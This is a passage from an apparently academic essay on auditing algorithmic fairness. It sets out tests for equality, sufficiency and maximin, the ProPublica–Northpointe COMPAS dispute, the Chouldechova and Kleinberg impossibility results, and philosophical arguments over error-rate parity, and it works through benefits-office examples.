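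The framework's "claim differentiator," J, is the feature that separates people with different claims. The auditor holds J fixed and compares the average benefit, E(U | J = j, A = a), across groups, where A is the group. An office that tops up incomes to €1,000 owes €200 to a household earning €800 and €600 to a household earning €400. If most of the minority earns €400 and most of the majority earns €800, the minority's average payment should be nearly three times the majority's, and equal averages would suggest an error.

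A statute settles who has which claim at the benefits office, but people disagree about who has which claim in hiring. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities she has developed by the time she applies, and the company's evidence of those abilities. If people with equal developed ability have equal claims, a group that went to worse schools can get fewer jobs without any deviation from the pattern. If claims depend on potential instead, and both groups have the same potential, their hiring rates should match. They also give counterexamples to the rule that rates should match whenever unjust disparities or faulty measurement explain the gap, so even full agreement about how the gap arose would not always settle who has which claim.

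### Criteria, metrics and tolerances

A criterion is a condition that a distribution either meets or fails, such as "everyone receives the same". A metric measures how far the distribution is from meeting the criterion. Since no large system will meet such a criterion exactly, Hertweck and colleagues recommend choosing a metric and a threshold, which together make an approximate criterion.

One criterion can have many metrics, and they may give very different results. Suppose an office owes €1,000 to each of 1,000 people and pays everyone except one person, who gets nothing. The Gini coefficient is 0.001, which is almost perfect equality. The range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest payment, is €1,000, the most it can be without overpaying somebody. An auditor who chose the Gini coefficient would pass the office, while one who chose the range would fail it. Both calculations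 are correct, but the auditors disagree about how much one person's total loss should count.

The best-known tolerance in this field is the American four-fifths rule, from employment guidelines of 1978. If one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's, the employer may be liable for discrimination. The rule was meant as a rule of thumb, but Hertweck and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that sellers of hiring software treat it as a hard limit. The result also depends on whether one compares the rates of favourable or unfavourable decisions. If an office pays 99 per cent of eligible people in one group and 90 per cent in another, the ratio is 0.91 and the office passes. But it wrongly leaves 1 per cent of eligible people unpaid in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, so the risk is ten times as high in the second group.

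An auditor can check equality and sufficiency from the actual distribution alone, but maximin also depends on what else the office could have done. Suppose the lowest income among an office's claimants is €790. The office satisfies maximin if every other way of spending the same budget would have left somebody below €790, but it falls €30 short if it could have left nobody below €820. The result depends on how well the auditor can predict the effects of the alternatives and on which ones she considers, so an office that wants to pass has a reason to limit the alternatives she considers.

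### Tests for the three principles

Let x again be what a person receives and t the threshold, and suppose that everybody in the comparison has an equal claim. Hertweck and colleagues propose the following tests, apart from small changes of notation:

| Principle | Pattern criterion | Pattern metric | Deviation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | xᵢ = xⱼ for all people i and j | Gini coefficient, variance, or largest x minus smallest x | The average x is the same in every group |
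| Sufficiency | xᵢ ≥ t for every person i | Share of people with x ≥ t | The share with x ≥ t is the same in every group |
| Maximin | No feasible distribution has a larger smallest x | Average x of the worst-off 5 per cent | Each group has the same share of its members in the worst-off 5 per cent overall, or the worst-off 5 per cent of each group have the same average x |

The deviation tests need tolerances too, for example a maximum gap of two percentage points.

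Equality alone does not determine how much each person is due, so the auditor must choose a baseline for measuring deviations. The authors mention one option in a footnote, which is to use the current average. If an office pays 970 people €1,000 and 30 people nothing, the average is €970. Each of the 970 would then count as overpaid by €30, although they received exactly what the law promised.

For sufficiency, a deviation is a failure to reach the threshold, whatever the size of the shortfall. The paper's example is a medicine that works only as a whole pill, so that a patient with half a pill is as ill as a patient with none. Money is different because part of a payment is still useful. Suppose a system guarantees everyone €1,000, but 5 per cent of each of two groups receive less. In one group, those people are each €10 short, and in the other they receive nothing. The system still passes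 because the same share of each group falls below the threshold. For payments, an auditor should probably compare the average shortfall as well.

The maximin example consists of two distributions of hourly wages. People whose names begin with A belong to group A, and those whose names begin with B belong to the marginalised group B.

| Hourly wage | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
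| €10 | Anna | Berta |
| €20 | Berta | Basti |
| €30 | Anton | Barbara |
| €40 | Basti | Anna |
| €50 | Adriana | Anton |
| €60 | Barbara | Adriana |

The smallest wage is €10 in both distributions, so maximin cannot separate them. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest wage, then the third, and so on, cannot either, because both contain the same six wages. The authors assume that the groups have similar talents and motivation and that the differences are statistically significant, although six people are too few to establish significance. They argue that somebody who cares about both maximin and structural injustice should prefer the first distribution.

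Five per cent of six people is less than one person, so this example uses the worst-off third instead. In the first distribution, that third is Anna and Berta, one from each group, while in the second it is Berta and Basti, both from group B. The other version of the test compares the worst-off third of each group, which here is one person. In the first distribution, that person earns €10 in group A and €20 in group B, and in the second, €40 and €10. The first distribution does better on both versions.

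The two versions can give different results. Suppose 45 of 900 people in group A receive €500, five of 100 people in group B receive nothing, and everybody else receives €1,000. The system passes one version because 5 per cent of each group are among the worst-off 5 per cent overall. But it fails the other because the worst-off 5 per cent average €500 in group A and zero in group B.

In the wage example, both distributions satisfy maximin perfectly if no feasible distribution has a minimum above €10. Neither then deviates from maximin, so the authors' own procedure requires no further test. Yet they consider the second distribution worse, so their test for maximin compares who is at the bottom, not who received less than they were due. That comparison may well be worth making, but the reason for it looks more like Rawls's separate principle of fair equality of opportunity than maximin.

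### Why group averages fail

One shortcut is to replace "individual" with "group" and "amount" with "average amount" in each principle. Equality then requires equal group averages, which is the same as the deviation test in the table. This may be why the shortcut looked harmless for so long. With the same replacements, sufficiency requires every group's average to reach the threshold, and maximin requires the lowest group average to be as high as possible.

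Suppose each person needs 100 units of food to survive. In one group of 100 people, 95 have 101 units each and five have 20 each. In another group of 100, 95 have 99 units each and five have 200 each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.95 | 104.05 |
| Average reaches 100? | No | Yes |
| People who reach 100 | 95 | 5 |

Five people die in the first group and 95 in the second, yet the shortcut classes the first group as below the minimum and the second as fine. The surplus of the five people with 200 units raises the second group's average without feeding anyone else. Comparing the shares who reach the threshold, 95 per cent and 5 per cent, correctly shows that the second group is worse off.

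The shortcut also fails for maximin. Suppose one group has 95 people with 200 units of food each and five with 20 each, an average of 191, while everyone in a second group has 120. Raising the lowest group average means giving any extra food to the second group, where nobody is in danger, rather than to the five people who have the least.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* used these group versions of sufficiency and maximin. Three of its four authors later rejected them. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) had also suggested maximin between groups, to avoid levelling down. A defender could say that a group's average measures its members' prospects, because someone who will become a random member of the group can expect the average amount. This is reasonable for small sums of money, but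 nobody who needed 100 units to live would choose the second group in the table for its higher average, since her chance of survival there would be 5 per cent.

### When errors cancel out

Averages can mislead even when the principle is equality. For example, two offices might each serve 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, with every person due €1,000. The first office makes no errors in group A, but in group B it underpays ten people by €500 each and overpays another ten by the same amount. The second office underpays ten people in group A by €500 each and overpays ten in group B by €500 each.

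| | First office, A | First office, B | Second office, A | Second office, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | €1,000 | €1,000 | €950 | €1,050 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Average shortfall | €0 | €50 | €50 | €0 |

Comparing average payments reveals the problem in the second office but not in the first, where the overpayments and underpayments in group B cancel out. One person's extra €500 doesn't help a neighbour who is €500 short. Comparing squared errors avoids this cancelling but ignores whether people were paid too much or too little. It therefore reveals the problem in the first office but not in the second, where all the losses are in one group and all the gains in the other. Heidari and colleagues object to equal accuracy as a measure of fairness for this reason, because it counts paying one employee more than she deserves and paying another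 less as the same kind of error.

The average shortfall detects the failures in both offices. Each person's shortfall is the amount due minus the amount received, or zero if they received enough, so overpayments to some people cannot offset underpayments to others. Preventing this offset is the main reason to count harmful deviations separately. The auditor should still record overpayments in a separate column, because they cost money that others might need and may reveal favouritism. They can also become harmful if the office later demands the money back.

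Heidari and colleagues proposed a more demanding test. They define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is what the person gets and d is what the person should get based on features society may hold people accountable for. Among people with the same d, the whole distribution of u, not just its average, must be the same in every group. Both offices would fail this test. However, estimating a whole distribution takes far more data than estimating an average, which is a problem for small groups. A system could also fail when two groups have identical shortfalls, because one group received more undeserved extras.

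In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) propose a standard called error fairness, which covers all groups at once. A program's prediction errors should be statistically independent of every feature of the people concerned, including unrecorded ones. To measure this, they suggest using a regression to predict the errors from the recorded features and reporting R², the share of the variation in the errors that the regression explains. A high R² means that the errors follow a pattern.

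Applied to payments, this method can miss the unfairness in the first office. If group membership is the only recorded feature, a linear regression on the signed errors has an R² of zero, because the average error is zero in both groups. But the errors do depend on the group, since group A has none. The definition of error fairness rules out this dependence, but the proposed metric doesn't detect it. The paper also mentions mutual information, which would detect it because it also measures nonlinear dependence.

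### Splitting an inequality index

The index that Speicher and colleagues split into parts between and within groups belongs to the generalised entropy family. They chose this family because its indices divide exactly, which the Gini coefficient does not. With the family's parameter set to 2, the index for n people with an average of μ is:

GE = (1/2n) × Σ [(xᵢ/μ)² − 1]

For each person, one divides the amount received by the average, squares the result and subtracts 1. The index is half the average of these numbers. Now divide the people into groups, and write m for the size of a group, ν for its average and G for the index calculated inside it:

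- Between groups: ½ × Σ (m/n) × [(ν/μ)² − 1]
- Within groups: Σ (m/n) × (ν/μ)² × G

The two parts add up to the total. In the first case of the thousand claimants, ν/μ is 1 for both groups, so the between-group part is zero. In the second case, the between-group part is ½ × (0.9 × 0.0628 − 0.1 × 0.4792) = 0.0043, out of a total of 0.0155.

The between-group share in case two, 28 per cent, is also the R² from a regression of the payment errors on group membership. The two figures are equal whenever everybody is due the same amount, because each is the between-group variance divided by the total variance.

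Inequality in outcomes is the wrong measure when people deserve different outcomes, so Speicher and colleagues score each person as the decision minus the deserved decision, plus 1. Someone wrongly refused scores 0, someone treated correctly scores 1, and someone given an undeserved benefit scores 2. The index measures how unequally the deviations are spread across individuals.

With these scores, errors can again cancel out. If ten of the 100 people in group B score 0, ten score 2 and the rest score 1, the group's average is 1, the same as in a group without errors, so the between-group part is zero. The errors do raise the total (to 0.05, with 100 people in each group), but all of it comes from the part within group B.

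The index can also rank a less accurate system as fairer. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files, and only 100 of them are eligible. A program cannot tell them apart, so it has to treat them all alike unless it decides at random. If it refuses everyone, it is right about 900 people and the index is 0.056. If it approves everyone, it is right about only 100, but the index falls to 0.012. This happens because undeserved benefits raise the average score, and the index divides by the square of that average. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove that the system their index ranks as fairest can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one. That is tolerable if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval, but the formula fixes the relative weight of the two errors, and an auditor may not agree with it.

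The between-group part also doesn't protect small groups especially well. In the paper's own example, one group makes up 70 per cent of the relevant people and another 30 per cent. If the larger group's rate of wrongful decisions is 0.8 and the smaller group's is 0.6, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. The gap is the same, but it counts for less when the smaller group has the higher rate. The authors present sensitivity to group size as an advantage over simple comparisons of rates, but for somebody worried about minorities it looks like a reason to keep the simple comparison.

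The between-group part also depends on how finely one divides the population. Splitting by race and sex together can never give a smaller figure than splitting by race alone, and if every person is a separate group, all inequality is between groups. On data about 5,786 American criminal defendants, one of the authors' models had a total inequality of nearly 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. With a few large groups and yes-or-no predictions, most of the variation will nearly always lie within groups, as it does even in case two, so the small between-group figure doesn't show that race and sex hardly mattered.

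Still, the division shows what happens when designers work on one part alone. Speicher and colleagues prove that if the system with the smallest total inequality at a given level of accuracy doesn't also have the smallest between-group part, choosing the system that does will raise the total. They also tested this on the defendants' data by tightening a constraint that narrowed the gap between how often the model wrongly predicted that white and non-white defendants would reoffend. As the constraint tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality rose over part of the range.

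*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups are not opposed, because both kinds of measure reflect the same moral concerns and there are few situations in which both apply and conflict. The experiment doesn't refute that argument, because it shows only that two numbers can move in opposite directions, which could happen even if both are based on a single principle.

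### Earlier attempts to match metrics to theories

Other writers had tried to connect fairness metrics with theories of justice more directly. Binns found that philosophical accounts of discrimination fitted algorithms poorly. Some trace the wrong to contempt, which a program cannot feel, and others to generalising about people, which a program does by design. He concluded that "fairness" in machine learning stands for a variety of egalitarian ideas, and that different ones suit different areas of life. Everyone should have a vote regardless of talent, for example, but jobs can depend on talent. He also suggested that it may be right for airport security to search all groups at the same rate, even if the underlying risks differ, for the sake of social solidarity. His work helps an auditor choose a principle but provides no formulas.

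Heidari and colleagues supplied some. They showed that four common metrics all follow from equality of opportunity if one makes different assumptions about what people deserve and what they get:

| What must match across groups | What a person deserves | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive decisions | The same as everyone else | The decision |
| Both error rates | The true outcome | The decision |
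| Accuracy | The same as everyone else | The squared error |
| Share of predictions that come true | The prediction | The true outcome |

The first three are versions of Rawls's view that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects. The last is a version of luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck instead of choice. The idea that a person can deserve a prediction is somewhat like the idea behind drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they create, whether or not an accident follows. The table is most useful for exposing assumptions. Anyone who compares error rates assumes that the recorded outcome is a fair measure of what each person deserves, though past injustice may have shaped it.

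In their 2021 paper, Kuppler and colleagues called the link between metrics and theories of justice weak, and argued that equality of opportunity is the wrong principle for errors. It allows people with different true outcomes to have different chances of an error. They saw no reason why anyone should deserve more errors than anyone else, so they preferred the same chance for everybody. But unequal chances can be justified if harmful errors matter more than harmless ones. The benefits office misjudges 1 per cent of eligible households and 20 per cent of ineligible ones. Equalising these rates would probably mean cutting off more families who need the money in order to stop more payments to families who don't qualify. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) complains more broadly that much of the technical literature relies on a naive understanding of the philosophy it cites.

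The 2022 paper by Kuppler and colleagues treats justice as a property of the rule for allocating goods and fairness as a property of the predictions. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay could be following a just rule while its program unfairly underestimates how likely women are to repay. Kuppler and colleagues add that justice and fairness do not conflict and need not be traded off. Hertweck and colleagues write that the pattern test and the deviation test may well conflict. The two positions are closer than they look, because perfect predictions under a just rule would satisfy both tests, but a designer choosing among imperfect systems may find that the one that fits the pattern best overall does not have the most even errors.

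Treating fairness as a property of the prediction alone is also questionable. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* points out that the same prediction can lead to different decisions, and treats fairness as a property of the decision rule. For example, a benefits office might telephone flagged households before stopping any payments, rather than stopping them immediately.

A 2018 paper already measured deviations with the formula u = a − d, and Michele Loi is an author of both that paper and the 2024 one. The 2018 paper treated d as given and discussed only equality of opportunity in detail. The 2024 paper also worked out tests for sufficiency and maximin.

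## How to choose which errors to compare

An auditor who has a formula for deviations must still choose whose deviations to compare. At the benefits office, she could compare the groups' false positive rates or their false negative rates. Or she could look only at the households that the program flagged and compare how often the flags were right in each group. This is the flags' reliability, or positive predictive value. With each measure, she treats a different set of people as equally deserving.

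| Measure | Whom it compares | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Everyone without the property | They all have the same claim to be left alone |
| False negative rate | Everyone with the property | They are all equally liable to a flag, or equally entitled to one if it brings help |
| Reliability of flags | Everyone flagged | A flag should be equally good grounds for action in every group |

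In the invented office, the choice of error measure hardly matters. The base rate of ineligibility is 5 per cent in both groups. Suppose the program catches 80 per cent of the ineligible households in each, which is 80 in the minority and 320 in the majority. With the wrongly flagged households included, the minority has 160 flags, half of them wrong, and the majority has 340, 6 per cent of them wrong. The minority does worse on false positives and on the reliability of flags, and only the false negative rates are equal. But when base rates differ, the same system can be worse for the minority on one measure and worse for the majority on another.

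### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial. The reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with arrest and jail records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treats any score of 5 or more, which the developer labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

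| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those with higher scores | 63% | 59% |
| Did not reoffend, among those with low scores | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

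Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued in a critique that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates and should have compared the reliability of the scores. On that measure the groups were close, at 63 and 59 per cent, and the small difference ran the other way. Other researchers found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

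In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters said that they had allowed for base rates. In a regression that adjusted for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender, black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. When only scores labelled "high" were counted as predictions, as Northpointe preferred, the disparity in false positives was threefold. A weaker argument relied on the odds of reoffending, which a higher score multiplied by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one. Its own table shows the opposite, with rates of 59 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for black defendants, because black defendants with lower scores already had higher odds of reoffending than white defendants with lower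 scores.

ProPublica also made a mistake in building its data. It dropped people whom it could not follow for two full years, but kept those among them who had already reoffended. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and distorted the figures on reliability, but barely changed the error rates. A false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders in the file do not affect it. An auditor who doubts the base rates in her data should therefore trust the error rates more than the reliability of flags. (Whether an arrest is a fair record of an offence is a separate problem.)

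The harm also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a policy that gives everyone above the cut-off one penalty and everyone below it a lighter one. The gap in average penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. If a low score meant release and a higher score meant twelve months in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average and white ones 2.8. But some authorities use risk scores to decide whom to help. If a higher score brought drug treatment or a place to live, the people with a complaint would be the reoffenders who missed out because they got low scores, and a larger share of white reoffenders than black ones got low scores.

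### Why no score passes every test

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. The argument rests on an equation that connects the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the reliability of flags (PPV) and the base rate p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula for the false positive rate follows from the definitions. A program with a false negative rate of FNR correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the people who have the property. For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the share of flags that are correct. The product of these two terms is the number of wrong flags per person with the property. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of people who have the property, gives the number of wrong flags per person without the property, which is the false positive rate.

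If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white and black defendants, the base rates in ProPublica's data would still have produced false positive rates of about 27 per cent for white defendants and 45 per cent for black ones. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics of ProPublica wanted, does not remove the imbalance either.

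The equation leaves one way out, which is for every flag to be right. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. A benefits office that stopped payments only after a claimant confessed might come close, but it would miss a lot of fraud.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

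- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent have the property.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the property and y the average score of people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) unless x = 1. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which makes the left-hand side the same too. But if the base rates differ, the right-hand side differs, so the equation can't hold for both groups. The only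 exception is x = 1 and y = 0, when the score predicts perfectly and the rearrangement would divide by zero.

A decision system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies equally to computers and to a panel of judges who write down probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend giving up any particular condition.

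ProPublica described this research under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. That wording equates a gap in error rates with bias, while Northpointe could have used the same theorem to argue that the gap was harmless. The theorem supports neither conclusion, but it does establish that somebody must choose which errors to compare. Chouldechova warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

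Both results take the base rates as given, but people may change their conduct when they know how a system will classify them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a designer can then satisfy error-rate balance and equal reliability together, but only by attaching different rewards or penalties to the same classification in different groups. Two flagged households might lose different amounts of money because one belongs to the minority. Most people would find that at least as objectionable as the gap between groups that it removes.

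### An example with calibrated scores

A program gives each claimant a score of 0.2 or 0.6 for the probability that their claim is ineligible, and an office stops paying those who score above 0.5. The claimants belong to two groups of 1,000, and 400 people in group A and 200 in group B score 0.6. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 20 per cent of the people who score 0.2 and 60 per cent of those who score 0.6 are ineligible.

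| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.6) | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and ineligible | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged but eligible | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged but ineligible | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and eligible | 480 | 640 |
| Base rate | 36% | 28% |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 640 (25%) | 80 of 720 (11.1%) |
| False negative rate | 120 of 360 (33.3%) | 160 of 280 (57.1%) |

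An eligible person in group A is more than twice as likely to lose her money as an eligible person in group B. Yet the program treats any two people with the same score alike, and a score means the same thing in both groups. The gap arises because a quarter of eligible people in group A have files that look like those of ineligible people, compared with a ninth in group B. Eligible people's average score is 0.30 in group A and 0.24 in group B, so the balance condition of Kleinberg and colleagues also fails.

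The office could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only 178 of the 400 people in group A who score 0.6. The other 222 would keep their money because of the group they belong to, while everyone in group B with the same score would lose theirs. Alternatively, it could stop payments to 125 people in group B who score only 0.2. That would raise B's rate to 25 per cent, but it would harm the 100 of them who are eligible and help nobody in group A.

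Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness through group parities?*, use simplified versions of COMPAS to reach a similar conclusion, that a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still fail parity tests because the groups' base rates differ. They consider separate cut-offs for different groups legitimate in some settings, but political, and would leave the decision to accountable officials rather than build it into the program.

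### Evidence of injustice, or arithmetic?

The gap seems fair if we replace the claimants with coins. The philosopher Brian Hedden used a thought experiment of this sort to argue against most of the group fairness criteria. Suppose, using the numbers above, that everyone in two rooms holds a coin with its true bias printed on it. In the first room, 400 coins have a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and 600 have a 20 per cent chance. In the second, 200 have a 60 per cent chance and 800 have a 20 per cent chance. Someone predicts heads for every coin marked 60 and tails for the rest. Nobody could predict better, and the predictions don't depend on the room. Yet the prediction will be wrong for about 25 per cent of the people whose coins land tails in the first room and 11.1 per cent in the second. Hedden concluded that fairness does not require equal error rates, because here they are unequal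 and nobody has a complaint.

Robert Long (2020) goes further in a paper subtitled *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*. Computer scientists speak of a "fairness trade-off" between calibration and equal false positive rates, which assumes that both are worth having. Long argues that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness, so giving it up for calibration does not make a system less fair. In the example, the argument would be that an eligible woman in group A suffers from being mistaken for a cheat, and she suffers just as much if the others mistaken for cheats belong to group B.

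Loi and colleagues reply that Hedden and Long's examples of fair predictions with unequal error rates involve groups that have no social significance. Having stood in the first room doesn't make anyone's life worse in general, so it does not follow that the same gap would be fair between, say, black and white Americans. This is logically correct, but somebody still has to explain why social significance makes a harmless gap unfair.

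In a second reply, *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) distinguish predictions based on data about one individual from predictions based on data about similar people. The number printed on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a claimant's 0.6 is the share of people with files like hers who turned out to be ineligible. Most predictions in data science are of the second type. Viganò and colleagues argue that the difference is morally important, so fairness may require a condition for people that it does not require for coins. They conclude that the group criteria may still be relevant for most applications, but they do not claim that unequal error rates are always unfair.

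Their distinction does point to a weakness in the comparison with coins. A coin's bias is a physical property, whereas the scores depend on somebody's decision about which files count as similar. Suppose that the office also had up-to-date wage records, and that these would divide the 400 people in group A who score 0.6 into 200 who score 0.9 and 200 who score 0.3. The new scores are also calibrated. The office would now flag only the 200 people at 0.9, of whom 20 are eligible. The false positive rate in group A would fall from 25 per cent to 3 per cent, below the rate in group B, although the program would miss half of the ineligible people in group A instead of a third. The original gap follows arithmetically once the scores and the cut-off are fixed, but perhaps the office never bought the wage records because it did not much care about errors in group A.

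The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the reliability of a score bears on what one should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how one should act. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In this case, the ratio is four to three in group A and one to two in group B, so the office errs towards suspicion in group A and towards leniency in group B. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect injustice, which an auditor would then have to investigate, but not as an injustice in itself.

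In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone make the suspicion more precise by proposing that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for advantaged ones. In their view, the injustice is smaller or absent if an innocent statistical artefact explains the poor performance, as in Hedden's case, and greater if the reason is objectionable. One of their examples is exam-supervision software that works worse on darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. They also hold powerful organisations to a higher standard than small ones.

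On this view, the office with no wage records wrongs group A if A is disadvantaged, the records are cheap and using them would do group B little harm. An office that had tried every available source and still had a gap would not wrong group A. However, the principle does not define "performance". The wage records reduce false positives in group A and raise accuracy there from 72 to 80 per cent, but they increase the share of ineligible people who escape detection. Lazar and Stone suggest testing a model over a range of reasonable cut-offs and leaving the final choice to those with the authority to make it. That helps keep a modeller's politics out of the model, but an auditor still has to decide which errors count as poor performance.

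*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on the size of an error-rate gap. It compares two algorithms, one of which processes video. Each has different error rates for different racial groups, but one seems more objectionable than the other. So even someone who thinks error-rate gaps matter needs a further fact to tell a bad gap from a tolerable one.

### Letting the reason for inequality decide

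Loi and colleagues offer a way of choosing the measure before anyone looks at the gap. To apply their principle of fair equality of chances, an auditor has to settle what justifies unequal outcomes (the justifier) and what people stand to gain or lose (the benefit). The familiar statistical criteria turn out to be special cases:

- If the true outcome justifies unequal treatment, and the decision is what benefits or harms people, the principle requires equal false positive and false negative rates.
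- If the decision justifies unequal outcomes, and the true outcome is what benefits or harms people, the principle requires positive and negative predictions to be equally reliable in every group.

Their example of the first case is a city that gives cash to keep children in school. If justice requires the money to go to all the children who would otherwise drop out, and to no others, then dropping out is the justifier and the money is the benefit. The city should therefore compare how often black and white children who would otherwise drop out receive the money. If black children are more likely to drop out and the error rates are equal, the black children the city refuses will be more likely to drop out than the white children it refuses. Loi and colleagues accept this awkward side effect. The error rates are also hard to measure in practice, because if the money works, a child who needed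 it will stay in school and the records will list her as someone who did not need it.

For the second case, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and advises some of them against it. If everybody who is told it is safe to race has an equal claim to survive, then the recommendation is the justifier and survival is the benefit, so the recommendation should be equally reliable for men and women. They admit that they picked this moral theory to fit the criterion. In insurance, a more natural example, people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whichever group they are from.

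At the benefits office, the benefit is the payment, and the law makes a household's actual eligibility the reason for paying it. Under the principle, the auditor should therefore compare error rates, and the gap between 25 and 11.1 per cent is a violation. For COMPAS, the right comparison depends on what could justify detaining someone before trial. If detention could be justified only by the fact that the person would reoffend, everyone who would not reoffend has an equal claim to release, and ProPublica compared the right people. If a high enough risk on the available evidence is sufficient, people with equal risk have equal claims, and a single cut-off treats them alike, provided that the scores measure risk correctly. The underlying disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe is probably about which of these justifies detention, though neither put it that way.

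The principle applies even if group membership doesn't cause the gap. Loi and colleagues imagine courts that convict 30 per cent of innocent black defendants and 20 per cent of innocent white ones. They think this is at least somewhat unfair even if something other than race explains it, provided that factor is reliably linked to race. Similarly, a grader who misjudges young people's essays would be unfair to a religious group with many young members, even without any religious bias. Hedden and Long would presumably disagree, and Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument here rests on intuition. They also consider the principle necessary for fairness but not sufficient, and expect that in many real cases it will require neither equal error rates nor equal reliability.

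### The case for a single criterion

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, thinks this much flexibility is dangerous. If error rates and reliability are both acceptable measures of fairness, a company can pick whichever suits its business and certify its own product as fair, which he calls "fairness shopping". He argues that the only formal criterion of procedural fairness is that predictions should be equally reliable in every group. This applies both to predictions that count against a person and to those that clear her.

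Hinsch's main argument is that decision-makers should estimate the risk of error from what they know. A false positive rate describes the risk for someone known not to have the property, but a bank that knew which applicants would repay would not need a score. The bank does know whom the program flagged, and a sound estimate should use all the available information. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb can work out his own risk of a false alarm. Security staff cannot know this about him, and Hinsch sees no general duty to treat people according to what only they can know about themselves.

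He adds that equal error rates can hide unequal reliability. Suppose the program in the calibrated example had group A's error rates, 25 and 33.3 per cent, in both groups. Because ineligible claims are rarer in group B, only 51 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with 60 per cent in group A. Flagged people in group B could complain that the office was acting against them on weaker evidence.

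The argument from knowledge is convincing as advice to the bank, which has to decide before it knows the outcome, but less so as advice to an auditor, who usually works from past cases and can often find out who was eligible. Loi and colleagues note that one can normally judge a procedure's fairness only in retrospect.

An example that Loi and colleagues adapt from Long's paper raises a bigger difficulty. A grader marks the papers of 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, giving each paper an A or a B.

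| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 | 201 |
| As given, and how many were right | 3, of which 2 | 300, of which 200 |
| Bs given, and how many were right | 300, of which 200 | 3, of which 2 |
| Chance that an A paper gets an A | 2% | 99.5% |

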